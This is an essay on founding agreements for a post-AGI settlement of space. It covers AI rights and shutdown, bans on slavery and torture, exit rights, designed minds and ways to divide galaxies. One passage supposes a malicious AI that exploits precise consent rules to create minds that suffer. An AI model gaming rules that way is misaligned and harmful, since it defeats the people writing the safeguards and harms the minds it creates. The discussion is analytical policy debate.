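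People already disagree about whether AI systems should have rights. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *We May Lose the Exceptionalism of Biological Life* expects the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to apply to AGI systems eventually, and considers its article against slavery and servitude particularly urgent. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among those who worry that such rights would make it harder to justify shutting down a dangerous system. Drawing on US law, Alexander and Simon reply that a court could recognise an AI as a person and still allow a reversible suspension that preserves its weights and state, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify. An agreement could therefore count AI systems among the possible victims of what it forbids without leaving people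 defenceless against dangerous ones.

The agreement might also protect digital minds from slavery before anyone knows whether they can suffer. Harsimony (2026), in *Personhood for digital minds is good*, proposes giving them legal liability and market rights, including ownership of their own labour, and treats their moral status as a separate question. Legal tests of this kind could support a ban on slavery but not a ban on torture, because a ban on torture forbids inflicting pain.

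**Beings designed to enjoy servitude.** The blog post *Minds Rights* describes a hypothetical robot that loves welding. It works happily for 20 hours, until fatigue would make its work unacceptable. Its life then ends, and someone loads a fresh copy of the same mind into the body for another shift. Billions of identical robots live this way, and none ever wonders whether it could do anything else.

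Under the narrow reading, the robots are not slaves, because none of them works unwillingly. Under the 1926 definition, they are slaves if they count as persons, since someone plainly exercises the powers of an owner over them. Consent usually makes no difference in human law either. As *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* notes, people cannot sell themselves into slavery, however willing they are. But a manufacturer could give up ownership of the robots, pay them wages and design them to hand the wages back. To forbid that, the agreement would have to restrict which desires AIs can be designed to have, and a rule that broad might also outlaw an AI assistant that likes being helpful.

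Consent is a weak safeguard whenever one party designs the other. A discussion of *The Elysium Proposal* describes a clever AI that wants to hurt a man called Steve, but must get enthusiastic consent from every mind it creates to being created and must not torture any of them. The AI can look for a design that would consent and then suffer in ways that horrify Steve. The forum post's objection to minds that lie about their suffering is useful here because a mind's own report may be the best evidence that something is wrong.

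**Indoctrination of children.** Parents might ask an AI tutor to ensure that their children never lose their faith. The narrow readings permit this, since the children may feel no pain and do no forced work. A broad reading of slavery could treat lasting control over someone's beliefs as a form of ownership. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests that forcibly aligning one's offspring with oneself could violate the Universal Rights. But all parents shape their children's beliefs, and a rule against doing so would abolish families and schools.

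The agreement could instead forbid particular methods, such as altering a child's brain so that doubt becomes impossible, while still allowing sermons and schooling. This is easier to enforce, but it would not cover a tutor who could get the same result through conversation. One commenter on *AI 2040*, who thinks brainwashing is harder to define than slavery or torture, suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who know nothing about what they would be giving up. For children, that rule would guarantee some knowledge of other ways to live, which is less than freedom from influence but much easier to define.

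### Rules, standards and revisable definitions

Drafters have to choose between precise rules and broad standards. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour, people know in advance exactly what they may do. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", covers situations that nobody foresaw, but someone has to decide what is reasonable.

Precise rules suit an automated enforcer, and Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcer would apply only a narrow code. But a hostile reader can work out from a precise rule exactly what is still legal, as in the example of the AI that wants to hurt Steve. A standard such as "no cruelty" is much harder to evade, but it gives great power to whoever interprets it, and judges in distant settlements might come to understand the same word quite differently.

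People write short rules partly because long ones are hard to remember and apply. Advanced AI could change this. If AGI can store detailed values without loss, as *AGI and Lock-in* argues, founders could leave thousands of worked cases, or an AI trained to judge as they would have. This would keep settlements consistent and close many loopholes, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes in far more detail than a short text could. For example, if they were wrong about which minds feel pain, every worked case could repeat the error.

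A softer form of lock-in would fix a word such as "torture" in the agreement but let its definition change. European human rights law has worked this way. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British interrogators in Northern Ireland who used hooding, loud noise, stress positions and deprivation of sleep, food and drink had treated prisoners inhumanly but had not tortured them. In 1999, in a case about beatings by French police, the court said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future, although the ban itself had not changed.

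A definition can also be narrowed. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. The department withdrew the advice two years later, after it had become public. If nobody could resist the agreement's enforcer, there might be no chance to correct a change like this.

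One protection would be to fix a core of clear cases, such as burning a prisoner to get a confession, and allow revision only outside it. Allowing definitions to expand but never contract would be simpler, but a mistaken expansion could then permanently outlaw what the mountaineer does. A fixed core seems best for torture and slavery, where typical cases are clear but unusual ones are not. A ban on triggering vacuum decay can be more precise because it concerns a physical event, though Forethought would still update the enforcers whenever someone discovered a new way to cause a disaster.

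### Whether avoiding atrocities is enough

Even if the drafting succeeds and every settlement obeys the floor forever, the future could still lose most of its potential value, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the *Better Futures* series. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia" as a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything we now want. He thinks the gain from reaching that society might be very small compared with what would still be missing.

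This could happen if the value of a future is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, including how well people's lives go, which kinds of beings exist and how much of the available space they use well. A future that scores 60% on each reaches less than 8% of the best possible value, because 0.6⁵ is about 0.078. This loss could occur without anyone suffering, so a ban on torture would not prevent it, and the inhabitants might not notice it.

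In the introduction to the series, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of that value in expectation, while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 72%. Cave (2026) likewise argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia, pursued with humility.

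How much the objection matters depends on how bad suffering is. MacAskill's personal estimate is that, given moral uncertainty, bad experiences should receive about four to ten times as much weight as good ones. Suppose a civilisation uses its resources perfectly except for a share that produces suffering as intense as the happiness those resources could have produced. The loss reaches 90% of the best feasible value when that share is about 8% if suffering gets ten times the weight, or 18% if it gets four times. A floor that prevents a very cruel future could therefore matter more than anything else in the agreement. If cruelty would have been rare anyway, MacAskill's missing value is the larger concern.

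The objection also relies on a contested view of value. Someone who thinks the value of a civilisation levels off once billions of people live well would see much less missing from a common-sense utopia. The objection is also hard to turn into a clause in the agreement, since MacAskill himself warns against committing to any one vision today.

Defenders of a minimal floor reply that letting others live by their own values has worked better than most other arrangements people have tried. One of them writes on the Alignment Forum that the alternative is an all-out war of ideas for the whole future and a bet that the winner will be better than liberalism.

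We can test the reply with a simple model. Suppose there are ten equally strong factions, only one of which would use space well, and that value grows in proportion to the space that faction controls. If the factions divide space equally and leave each other alone, the future is certain to achieve a tenth of its potential. If they fight until one controls everything, the future has a one in ten chance of achieving all of it. The expected value would be the same if fighting destroyed nothing, so dividing space is better by whatever the fight would destroy. Its advantage is greater if ruthless factions tend to win wars. A peaceful contest that better arguments tended to win could do better than both, and a floor of universal prohibitions would still allow one.

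The historical evidence is more mixed. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, but it did not protect Calvinists, and the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. Factions have tended to accept such settlements when neither side could win without unacceptable losses, so this history is weak evidence of how a faction with a decisive lead in AI would behave.

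UmamiCuboid, a commenter on *AI 2040*, doubts that live and let live is the obvious winner, citing the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which was terrible for the country's women. UmamiCuboid also considers the bans on slavery and torture ill-defined and far from sufficient. The Afghan example shows that tolerance between governments can harm the people those governments mistreat. It does not show that continued war would have produced a better society, since twenty years of war had not done so securely. Read narrowly, neither ban would stop a government from keeping girls out of school. Broader bans would protect them only if someone were willing and able to enforce them. Without enforcement, the girls' main protection would be the ability to leave.

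## Local self-government and the right to leave

Most of these proposals would let each society make its own laws above the common floor, however strict or eccentric, as long as its members can leave and live elsewhere. The idea is much older than the literature on space. The blog Survey & Range finds it in several authors, including the philosophers Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas and the blogger Scott Alexander, and says the need for consent complicates it badly. These three writers all want societies to tolerate one another, but they differ greatly on how much the central authority should do.

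### Three versions of the model

Part III of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from a thought experiment in which you can create any world, along with its people, by imagining it. The people can stay or imagine a world they would like better and move there, and everyone in the new world has the same power. A world is stable if nobody in it would rather belong to another one that they think would last.

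Tyrants do badly under these rules. Suppose ten people produce 100 units between them, and a ruler keeps 55 and gives the other nine 5 each. If those nine could produce 63 units without him, or 7 each, they will leave. To keep them, he has to give them at least 7 each, which leaves him at most 37, the amount his presence adds. Nozick concludes that competition between worlds would give everyone what they contribute, unless all the members of a world agree to share differently.

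People in real life cannot create their neighbours by imagining them, so Nozick replaces the worlds with communities that people may join if the members accept them, and may reshape or leave. He calls this arrangement the framework. The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. A commune may refuse to let anyone opt out of equal sharing, and another community may restrict books or sexual behaviour. The central authority would mainly stop communities from invading one another, judge disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick leaves many questions open, including what leavers may take with them and whether they owe anything for their education. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he still held in 2001 that a society should use force only to uphold a set of negative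 rights, meaning rights against interference.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He argues from freedom of conscience that nobody should force people to live in a way they think wrong, so people must be free to form associations and to leave them. The central authority keeps the peace between groups. It has no duty to make life within each group just, and it does not step in when a group treats its own members harshly. Members do not need to have examined and chosen their way of life, because Kukathas thinks it is enough that they go along with it. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticized theories of this kind, arguing that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. For example, a girl who marries young and has little schooling may never be able to use her right to leave.

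Scott Alexander gives the centre much more power in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group large enough to found a colony, including conservatives, feminists, libertarians and dieters. Their common government, UniGov, keeps an army to crush any invader, stops pollution that would harm other islands, and prevents anyone from broadcasting to an island whose people do not want to listen. Anyone can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy. If an island uses the slightest coercion to keep people, UniGov burns its city. A UniGov representative teaches every child a class about the other islands and how to reach them, and UniGov's own capital admits anybody who asks.

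Two of these powers conflict. An island may shut out as much outside information as it likes, but its children must still learn what the other islands are like. Alexander sides with the children, which gives UniGov a role in education that a strict community might resent more than anything else UniGov does. Nozick also thinks that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he notes that a community might not want its young to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He does not resolve the problem. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court leaned towards the community and let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

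### How leaving might keep the future open

Nozick contrasts designing a good society in advance with finding one by filtering. He thinks nobody understands people well enough to design one. Filtering means that people try many kinds of community, abandon or change the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. They also remember what they rejected and can try it again when circumstances change. If this works, no founding generation can fix the future, because people will leave communities built on bad ideas and be drawn to better ones.

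The possibility of leaving can also improve a society that nobody leaves. Alexander expects employers on an oppressive island to make concessions once their workers can all move to the communally owned factory nearby. But the threat of leaving only works on rulers who need people. The ruler in the example above depended on nine others for his income. If AI systems did all the work, he would lose no income when they left. Under Nozick's competition, communities would still pay people what they contribute, but that would be close to zero, and no other community would have an economic reason to bid for them. This seems a more serious problem for exit after AGI than a shortage of ships.

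Free movement does not guarantee variety either. srconstantin (2014) argues in *Exit Voice and Empire* that when one group is hugely successful, people usually gain more by nudging it towards their own views than by building a rival from scratch. Nozick mentions an extreme case where a community's total welfare grows with the square of its membership. Each member's equal share then rises with every arrival, so people keep leaving smaller communities for larger ones, and everyone could end up in a single society without being forced. Ralf Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that the framework permits diversity without requiring it.

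People also move less than the theory assumes. Alexander notes that Americans can drive to another state with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. He doubts that the archipelago is a practical plan, and ends up treating it as a pure case to compare real societies with.

So we can conclude little from the fact that people stay. Bader argues that it counts in a community's favour only if leaving would be free and nobody is forcing them to remain. In the earlier example, the cost of moving determines how much the ruler can take. If moving costs each of the nine people 3 units, he can pay them 4 each instead of 7 and keep 64 for himself. If it costs them 7 each, he can take everything.

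### Leaving across interstellar distances

To leave, a person must know of an alternative, have a way to get there, find someone who will let them in, and be capable of wanting to go. The first three are often difficult on a single planet and much harder between stars.

A settlement could carry an archive describing every society that existed when it launched, but news of later ones would arrive years late, through receivers that the local government might control. Suppose someone hears of an attractive society 50 light-years away. The news is already 50 years old, a request for admission takes 50 years to get there, and the reply takes another 50. If the traveller then sets out at half the speed of light, the journey takes 100 years. They arrive 200 years after asking, and the government that promised to admit them 150 years earlier may no longer exist.

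Digital minds could travel much faster, as a signal, and would experience no delay. They would need a transmitter at home and someone at the destination willing to run them on a computer. But sending a mind as a signal makes a copy, and if the authorities keep the original running, that version of the person is still captive. An exit right for digital minds would therefore need rules for the version left behind.

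Existing law protects admission less than any other part of exit. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. Nozick's communities can also turn people away. Alexander's capital provides for admission, and a founding agreement would need something similar, because a traveller refused entry after a century in transit has nowhere else to go. But an unlimited duty to admit would be easy to abuse. A hostile settlement could copy a billion minds and send them all to the same refuge, so the duty might have to cover each person only once.

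The simplest remedy is to shorten the journey by having several independent societies in each star system, or at least one neutral refuge that accepts anyone. Most people could then leave their society without crossing interstellar space. But no group could have a star system to itself, even though some settlers would want one. The refuge would also have to stay independent of its neighbours for as long as they lasted, which raises the problem of who would enforce the right to leave.

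### Members who never want to leave

A society can stop its members from leaving even if it has no walls or guards. Slate Star Codex discusses the example of traditional purity rules among the Romani. Members regard outsiders as unclean because outsiders don't know the rules and so can't obey them, while outsiders regard the Romani as thieves. Anyone the community's court expels therefore loses the only company they could bear, and the threat of expulsion is enough to make people obey the court.

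Upbringing of this kind is powerful, but some children still grow up to doubt what their parents taught them. A society that designed its members could shape their values much more effectively. Nozick's thought experiment faces this problem, because someone could imagine a world and fill it with people who most want to live there, even as "abject slaves", and who would never choose to leave. Nozick therefore forbids imagining people whose description logically implies that they most want to live in that world, or giving them a history that the person imagining them knows will cause them to want it. Bader explains that without some such restriction, any world could trivially count as stable, and the model would be meaningless.

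Nozick can simply stipulate his ban in a thought experiment, but for real designers it would have to be a law, and it is hard to see how to write one. Every mind has some preferences, and its maker must either choose them or leave them to chance. Nozick limits the ban to what the imaginer knows, reasoning that the imaginer cannot exploit what he does not know. A company with a mature science of minds would nearly always know what its minds would prefer, so the ban would cover almost every mind it made.

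Bader suggests that the model could avoid the problem by generating its populations at random. A founding agreement could likewise require some random variation in the outlook of new minds. If one in a hundred were inclined to question the local way of life, a settlement of a million would have 10,000 doubters. Inspectors might be able to check for this variation when minds are made, without watching anyone afterwards. But the rule would require people to create children they expect to be unhappy at home, and many parents would hate it.

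Without some rule about designing people, a right to leave could be legally guaranteed but meaningless. In MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a dictator after AGI has no need to watch or control citizens who want to obey. Such a regime could open its borders, and inspectors would find no dissidents. MacAskill also worries that moral progress could end in societies with no dictator. If progress comes mainly from new generations who do not simply inherit their elders' views, people may end it by designing their children to agree with them. This case is a particular problem for Kukathas, because he counts members as free if they go along with their way of life, and designed members would do so perfectly.

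Self-modification is harder to condemn, because people do it to themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to make his faith immune to any evidence, and a political extremist who makes his loyalty irrevocable to prove it. Moderate people might do something similar under pressure to show that they abhor whatever their neighbours condemn. Such a change can also be self-perpetuating, because someone who chooses to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, will never ask anyone to reverse it.

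Nozick thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, and would also let them bind themselves never to do so. But he wants the framework itself to always stay voluntary, and he notes that even if everyone signed away their freedom, the framework would start working again when the next generation came of age. That reassurance depends on people dying and having children who differ from them, so it fails if the people who bind themselves live forever or design successors to match themselves.

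In the 2026 exchange about believers who tell an AI to keep them faithful, the defender of "live and let live" expected dogma to drift over the centuries. Creeds have drifted because believers die, memories are imperfect and children argue, and AI could remove all of these causes. The defender also thought that even believers who enforced their creed for a billion years would probably make something good and beautiful out of it.

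Even a rare practice can become widespread if nobody can reverse it. Suppose that in each century, 1% of the people who are still free to change their minds give up that freedom permanently. After 10,000 years about 37% would still be free, and after 50,000 years fewer than 1%. A steady supply of new people with open minds would slow or prevent this, so rules about how people design their children probably matter more than rules about what adults do to themselves.

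The defender's proposed rule against uninformed permanent commitments would protect a believer who had heard of only one religion, but not stop a zealot who had studied the alternatives and still wanted certainty. A stricter rule could require any change that would make a belief permanent to be temporary at first. The zealot would live with the change for ten years, return to his earlier state of mind long enough to compare the two, and then decide again. Nozick would probably object, since he rules out compulsory information and waiting periods for people who want to join a new community. But there is a good reason to treat the cases differently, because someone who joins a strange commune can still come to regret it, while the zealot would lose that ability.

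### Ten frozen societies

Suppose ten societies each hold a tenth of the available resources. Each has different values that will never change, and none can conquer another. Whether this is value lock-in for civilisation as a whole depends on what was possible before. If a thousand systems of value once had a real chance of guiding powerful societies and only ten still do, then by Finnveden and colleagues' definition there has been a drastic lock-in, despite the variety that remains. If there were only ever ten candidates, no values have been ruled out, and the lock-in is in the share of resources each one controls.

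An exit right would change little in either case. Members who share their society's values don't want to leave, and the rare member who doesn't share them could move only to one of the other nine societies.

Variety among frozen societies is also worth less than it seems. Suppose that one of a thousand possible systems is far better than the rest, that nobody knows which, and that the value of the future depends only on the share of resources that system governs. If ten frozen societies with different systems, picked at random, each govern a tenth of the resources, there is a 1% chance that one of them has the best system, so in expectation they achieve 0.1% of what is possible. A single frozen society that governed everything would have a 0.1% chance of having the best system, so its expected achievement is also 0.1%. Having ten societies makes a total loss slightly less likely, but even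 a hundred would not raise the average.

Suppose that one of the ten can still revise its views and has a 50% chance of eventually finding the best system. The expected achievement rises fiftyfold, to about 5%, even if the other nine never learn from it. Founders who want an open future should therefore care more about how many societies can still learn than about how many different societies there are.

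The result depends on the assumption that only one system has much value. Someone who thinks most decent societies are about equally valuable could be content with ten decent societies that could never change. People in an open society may also persuade each other to adopt a worse system.

### Augsburg and Westphalia

For about 250 years, the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories, combined local control of religion with a right to leave. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let most princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and it allowed subjects who held the other faith to sell their property, pay the customary dues and move away with their families. It gave Calvinists and Anabaptists no such protection.

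This freedom belonged to rulers. The treaty fixed who would decide a territory's religion but largely left the decision open, so the religion could change whenever a new prince inherited the territory. Between 1556 and 1583 the rulers of the Palatinate made it Lutheran, then Calvinist, then Lutheran again, then Calvinist again, although the treaty gave Calvinism no legal standing. Each time, subjects had to conform, keep quiet or leave. But one clause required a prince-bishop who became a Protestant to give up his office and its lands, which was meant to keep the Church's territories Catholic. When the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his state, he lost the five-year war that followed.

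The Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which ended the Thirty Years' War, took much of this choice away from the princes. It extended the settlement to Calvinists and, across most of the Empire, fixed public worship and church property as they had stood on 1 January 1624 (the "normal year" rule). A ruler who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too. When the elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. Recognised minorities that had worshipped openly in 1624 could continue to do so. Others could pray at home and send their children to schools elsewhere, and a prince who wanted to expel them had to give them at least three years to leave. Most of these protections did not apply in the Habsburgs' own lands, and smaller sects such as the Anabaptists still had none.

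The expulsion of Lutherans from Salzburg in 1731 shows how weak the right to leave could be. The archbishop called about 20,000 of them rebels, ordered them out, and gave those without property eight days to go. Protestant states objected but could not stop him. Most of the exiles found a home because the king of Prussia invited them to East Prussia, which needed farmers because plague had emptied many farms twenty years earlier. The exiles could also walk to the border. Emigrants from a distant star would have no border within walking distance and, if AI systems did the farming, no host who needed farmers.

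The Peace of Westphalia gave individuals more religious freedom but gave territories less. A Saxon could privately change his faith, but Saxony could not change its public worship unless the ruler and his subjects both agreed. In return, the Empire never had another religious war on the scale of the Thirty Years' War. The normal year, 1624, was a compromise reached after hard bargaining over property. Protestants had asked for 1618, and the emperor for a date after his victories of the late 1620s. Whichever church held a monastery on January 1, 1624 generally kept it, even if the people living around it later changed their faith.

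## Dividing resources without fixing who holds power

An agreement that divides the stars could freeze ownership as the normal year did for monasteries, but for much longer.

MacAskill argues that if defence stayed dominant over attack, star systems would change hands only when their owners gave them away or traded them. Windfalls on Earth often don't last as long. In 1832 Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie traced the families and found that the winners' sons were no richer or better educated than the sons of men who had won nothing. Fortunes shrink when heirs divide them, managers waste them or governments tax them. An owner who never died, had competent AI managers and could hold off any attacker might avoid all of this.

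The amounts at stake are also far larger. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example that a country or company could gain a billionfold increase in energy within the solar system alone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that resources beyond the solar system are enormous but finite, so a civilisation with a tiny share must shrink or die sooner than one with a large share.

Freezing ownership need not lock in values, because owners can still change their minds. But it would if the owners lived forever and kept their views.

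### Six ways to divide the stars

Suppose there are three factions. The Investors are 5% of the population and have 60% of the wealth. The Fleet is 15% of the population, has 25% of the wealth and controls nearly all the ships and weapons. The Public is the other 80%, with 15% of the wealth. The table assumes that everyone at an auction bids all they have.

| Rule | Investors | Fleet | Public | What the rule makes permanent |
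|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Almost nothing | Almost everything | Almost nothing | A temporary lead in launching |
| Auction | 60% | 25% | 15% | The distribution of wealth on the day of sale |
| Equal shares per person | 5% | 15% | 80% | The list of people who count that day |
| Lottery with one prize | 5% chance of everything | 15% chance of everything | 80% chance of everything | One lucky draw |
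| Shares by bargaining power | Little | Most | Little | The military balance at the time |
| Reserve for later generations | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Who guards the reserve and who may open it |

First come, first served is the default if nobody agrees on another rule. It rewards whoever expands fastest and encourages wasteful racing that a common rule could prevent. President Trump's November 2026 proclamation on space called for "a permanent presence by American citizens" (Novelly, 2026, *Trump calls for space development on election night*). Under first come, first served, such a presence would be the best way to gain ownership, even though it doesn't amount to ownership itself.

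In a real auction, people who care only about Earth would not bid for galaxies, however rich they were. Galaxies would go disproportionately to people who are wealthy and patient, or who want as many future lives as possible to go well by their own standards. The outcome also depends on who receives the money. If the auctioneer divides the proceeds equally among everyone, the result is much the same as giving each person an equal claim and letting them sell it.

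Equal shares favour the values of the largest populations, so deciding whom to count is the hard part. Closing the list of recipients on a fixed date leaves anyone born later dependent on other people's generosity, while keeping it open lets a faction gain territory by producing more people. Galaxies may also be hard to divide. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about four billion within reach, roughly one for every two people alive today.

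A lottery could decide who gets which galaxy, and nobody can influence a fair draw by lobbying or spending more. With billions of small prizes, each faction would win a share of the galaxies close to its share of the population. If there were only one prize, everything would be used according to one set of values, which would be a very bad gamble for someone who wants little more than a good life. Someone who only wants as many galaxies as possible would be indifferent between the single draw and an equal share, because the expected number of galaxies is the same.

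The US government tried three of these rules in what is now Oklahoma. In the land run of 1889, tens of thousands of settlers raced for plots, and some, the "Sooners", had slipped in early and hidden. The government used a lottery for another area in 1901, which removed the reason to sneak in early, and sold a third by sealed bids in 1906. But all three rules only determined which settlers got land, and none gave the Native nations a say in whether to open it. Future generations would similarly have no say if people alive today divided up every star.

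Dividing resources by bargaining power gives the strongest faction about what it could have seized, so it has little reason to fight. But people who expect this rule will spend the years before the agreement trying to become stronger. The public might also have very little to bargain with. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once nobody needs human labour for the economy or the army.

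A reserve avoids choosing between today's factions, but someone has to keep settlers out of it in the meantime, and those guards would be well placed to take it.

### The treaty in *AI 2040*

The epilogue of *AI 2040* and its supplement on governing space combine several of these rules. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, gives the fullest outside description. Scott Alexander, Forethought and readers on the Alignment Forum add other details.

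In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that other countries later join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in exchange for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Each country with AIs then either gives them its own values or leaves the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs settle any conflicts through economic bargaining too complex for people to follow. After 2040, superintelligences help plan the settlement of the stars in consultation with human governments. The United States and China would therefore have much more influence than other countries, and AIs would work out most of the terms.

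In a reply to readers of *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, one of the scenario's authors treats the epilogue's details as a sketch of what a solution might look like. The author thinks people should mostly hand such questions to AIs by that stage, but concedes that making AIs wise enough may be very difficult.

The treaty spreads claims to space widely across humanity. A reader on the Alignment Forum describes them as tickets, each worth on average about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. Alexander also mentions an auction to determine who gets how many galaxies. According to the LessWrong critic, people may sell their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. Forethought reports that the supplement suggests every probe might carry a nightwatchman to enforce the claims.

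The epilogue also proposes giving 10% of the universe's resources to people who behaved altruistically. The critic doubts this would do much good, because people afraid of permanent inequality will hoard wealth rather than act kindly in the hope of a reward, and because any measure of altruism would be easy to game. If the measure were money donated, for instance, the rich could buy a share. Whoever defined altruism would also be choosing which values received the extra 10%.

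Another part of the supplement would release resources slowly, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

Some readers worry more about which governments get a share. One forum writer fears that a dictator might hold arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people if China developed AGI jointly with the United States and received part of the universe, perhaps in proportion to its population. Distributing resources widely among individuals would reduce this danger only if states could not take their citizens' tickets.

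### What a galaxy might cost

If people can sell their claims, the price determines how quickly ownership concentrates. In early 2026, a forum writer made a rough estimate of that price, assuming total world assets of about $500 trillion and enough reachable matter for 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. If buyers valued all those galaxies as much as everything people own today, each would cost $25,000. The low end of the estimate, $250, assumes that the galaxies together sell for 1% of world assets. The writer expects that if they sold for less, whoever is in power a thousand years later would declare the sale unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the buyers' probes. Both figures refer to money invested in the stock market today, and the writer has little confidence in the estimate.

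If galaxies sold for $250 each, a $500 billion fortune would buy two billion of them, a tenth of the total. At $25,000 each, it would buy 20 million, or a thousandth of the total. An equal share for each of eight billion people would be two and a half galaxies, worth between $625 and $62,500 at those prices.

The Alignment Forum reader who described the tickets doubts that mass selling could happen. If everyone receives a ticket, there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell, even if most people care only mildly about distant space. This is plausible at the high price, where buying every galaxy would take the equivalent of all the world's wealth, but less so at the low price, where it would take $5 trillion. The price depends on how many people would sell cheaply, and buyers could build up very large holdings by finding only those people.

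The critic compares the treaty to the privatisation of Russian industry. In 1992 the Russian government began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. But vouchers were only part of the cause. Managers bought up shares in their own firms, and in 1995 the government let a few bankers acquire some of the largest oil and metal companies through rigged auctions. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that.

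Russians were also selling during a collapse in living standards. By Alexander's account, the citizens of *AI 2040* each receive a dividend equivalent to $1.6 million in 2035, so they would not need to sell a galaxy to meet basic needs. They might still sell one because they had no use for it or did not understand its value, and their descendants could not undo the sale.

### Why the critic objects to permanent inequality

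*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that even a small amount of redistribution might let the poor of the future live like kings. The LessWrong critic replies that the important difference is how long people would live. An extra mansion adds little to a rich person's life, but a thousand galaxies could power about a thousand times as many years of thought and experience as one. The owner of one galaxy would live an extremely long time, but only about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand.

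Whether that is unjust depends on one's view of equality. It also matters for a founding agreement because the larger owner would decide which values guide a thousand times as much of the future.

The critic's other main worry is that if people believe AGI will freeze everyone's wealth where it stands, they have a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand, by taking reckless bets or by fighting safety measures that might delay a payout. The supplement describes a similar danger in dividing space by bargaining power. People would spend the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic thinks an epilogue in which present wealth buys galaxies encourages the same behaviour.

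### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic's first remedy is to make each person's share inalienable, so that owners could not transfer it even by choice. They could not sell it, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. The critic points out that the law already bars people from selling their organs, and that Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits.

American history also suggests that a temporary ban on sales is much weaker. An 1887 act divided many Native American reservations into individual plots that the owners could not sell for 25 years. In 1906 Congress allowed the restriction to be lifted early, and by 1934 about two-thirds of the land in those plots had gone to non-Native owners. In Alaska, a 1971 settlement gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional and village corporations and barred them from selling the shares for 20 years. Before that ban expired,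 Congress instead extended it indefinitely, but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it. The effect of a waiting period for galaxies would similarly depend on who could shorten or extend it.

A ban on sales would block trades that help both sides. A monk who wants only a quiet monastery on Earth has little use for his two and a half galaxies. A neighbour who wants to fill them with happy people would gladly build him the monastery in exchange. The critic doubts that space would lie unused, because nearly everyone could mine their share and send the output home. That would work for nearby stars but not for most galaxies, which are so far away that even a message sent from them could never reach home.

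Inalienable titles might also leave real control with someone other than the owner. In the discussion of galaxy prices, one commenter argued that no long-term wealth is passive, because it takes constant attention and tends to pass to the people who manage it. An owner who hired an AI to run a galaxy in the next cluster could keep the title forever and never influence anything there. Buyers could also get around the ban on sales by paying an owner to appoint the manager they wanted.

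Short leases would be a reasonable compromise for nearby property. The monk could rent out a star for 50 years, spend the income and then decide again. He would regularly regain control, so his tenant could not treat a temporary deal as a permanent transfer of power. Short leases would not work for a galaxy millions of light-years away, because they would expire long before the tenant arrived.

### Releasing the stars in stages

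The critic's other remedy is to divide only a little at first. Under the supplement's schedule, 90% of resources would be unallocated after the first round, 80% after a century and 70% after a millennium. If each later date were ten times further off than the one before, 40% would remain unallocated after a million years, and the tenth and last round would come after ten billion years.

The early delays would lose almost none of the resources. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable volume out of reach each year. A thousand years of waiting would therefore lose about one part in five million of the unallocated resources. A billion years would lose roughly a fifth, so by the last rounds, some of what they were meant to share would already be out of reach.

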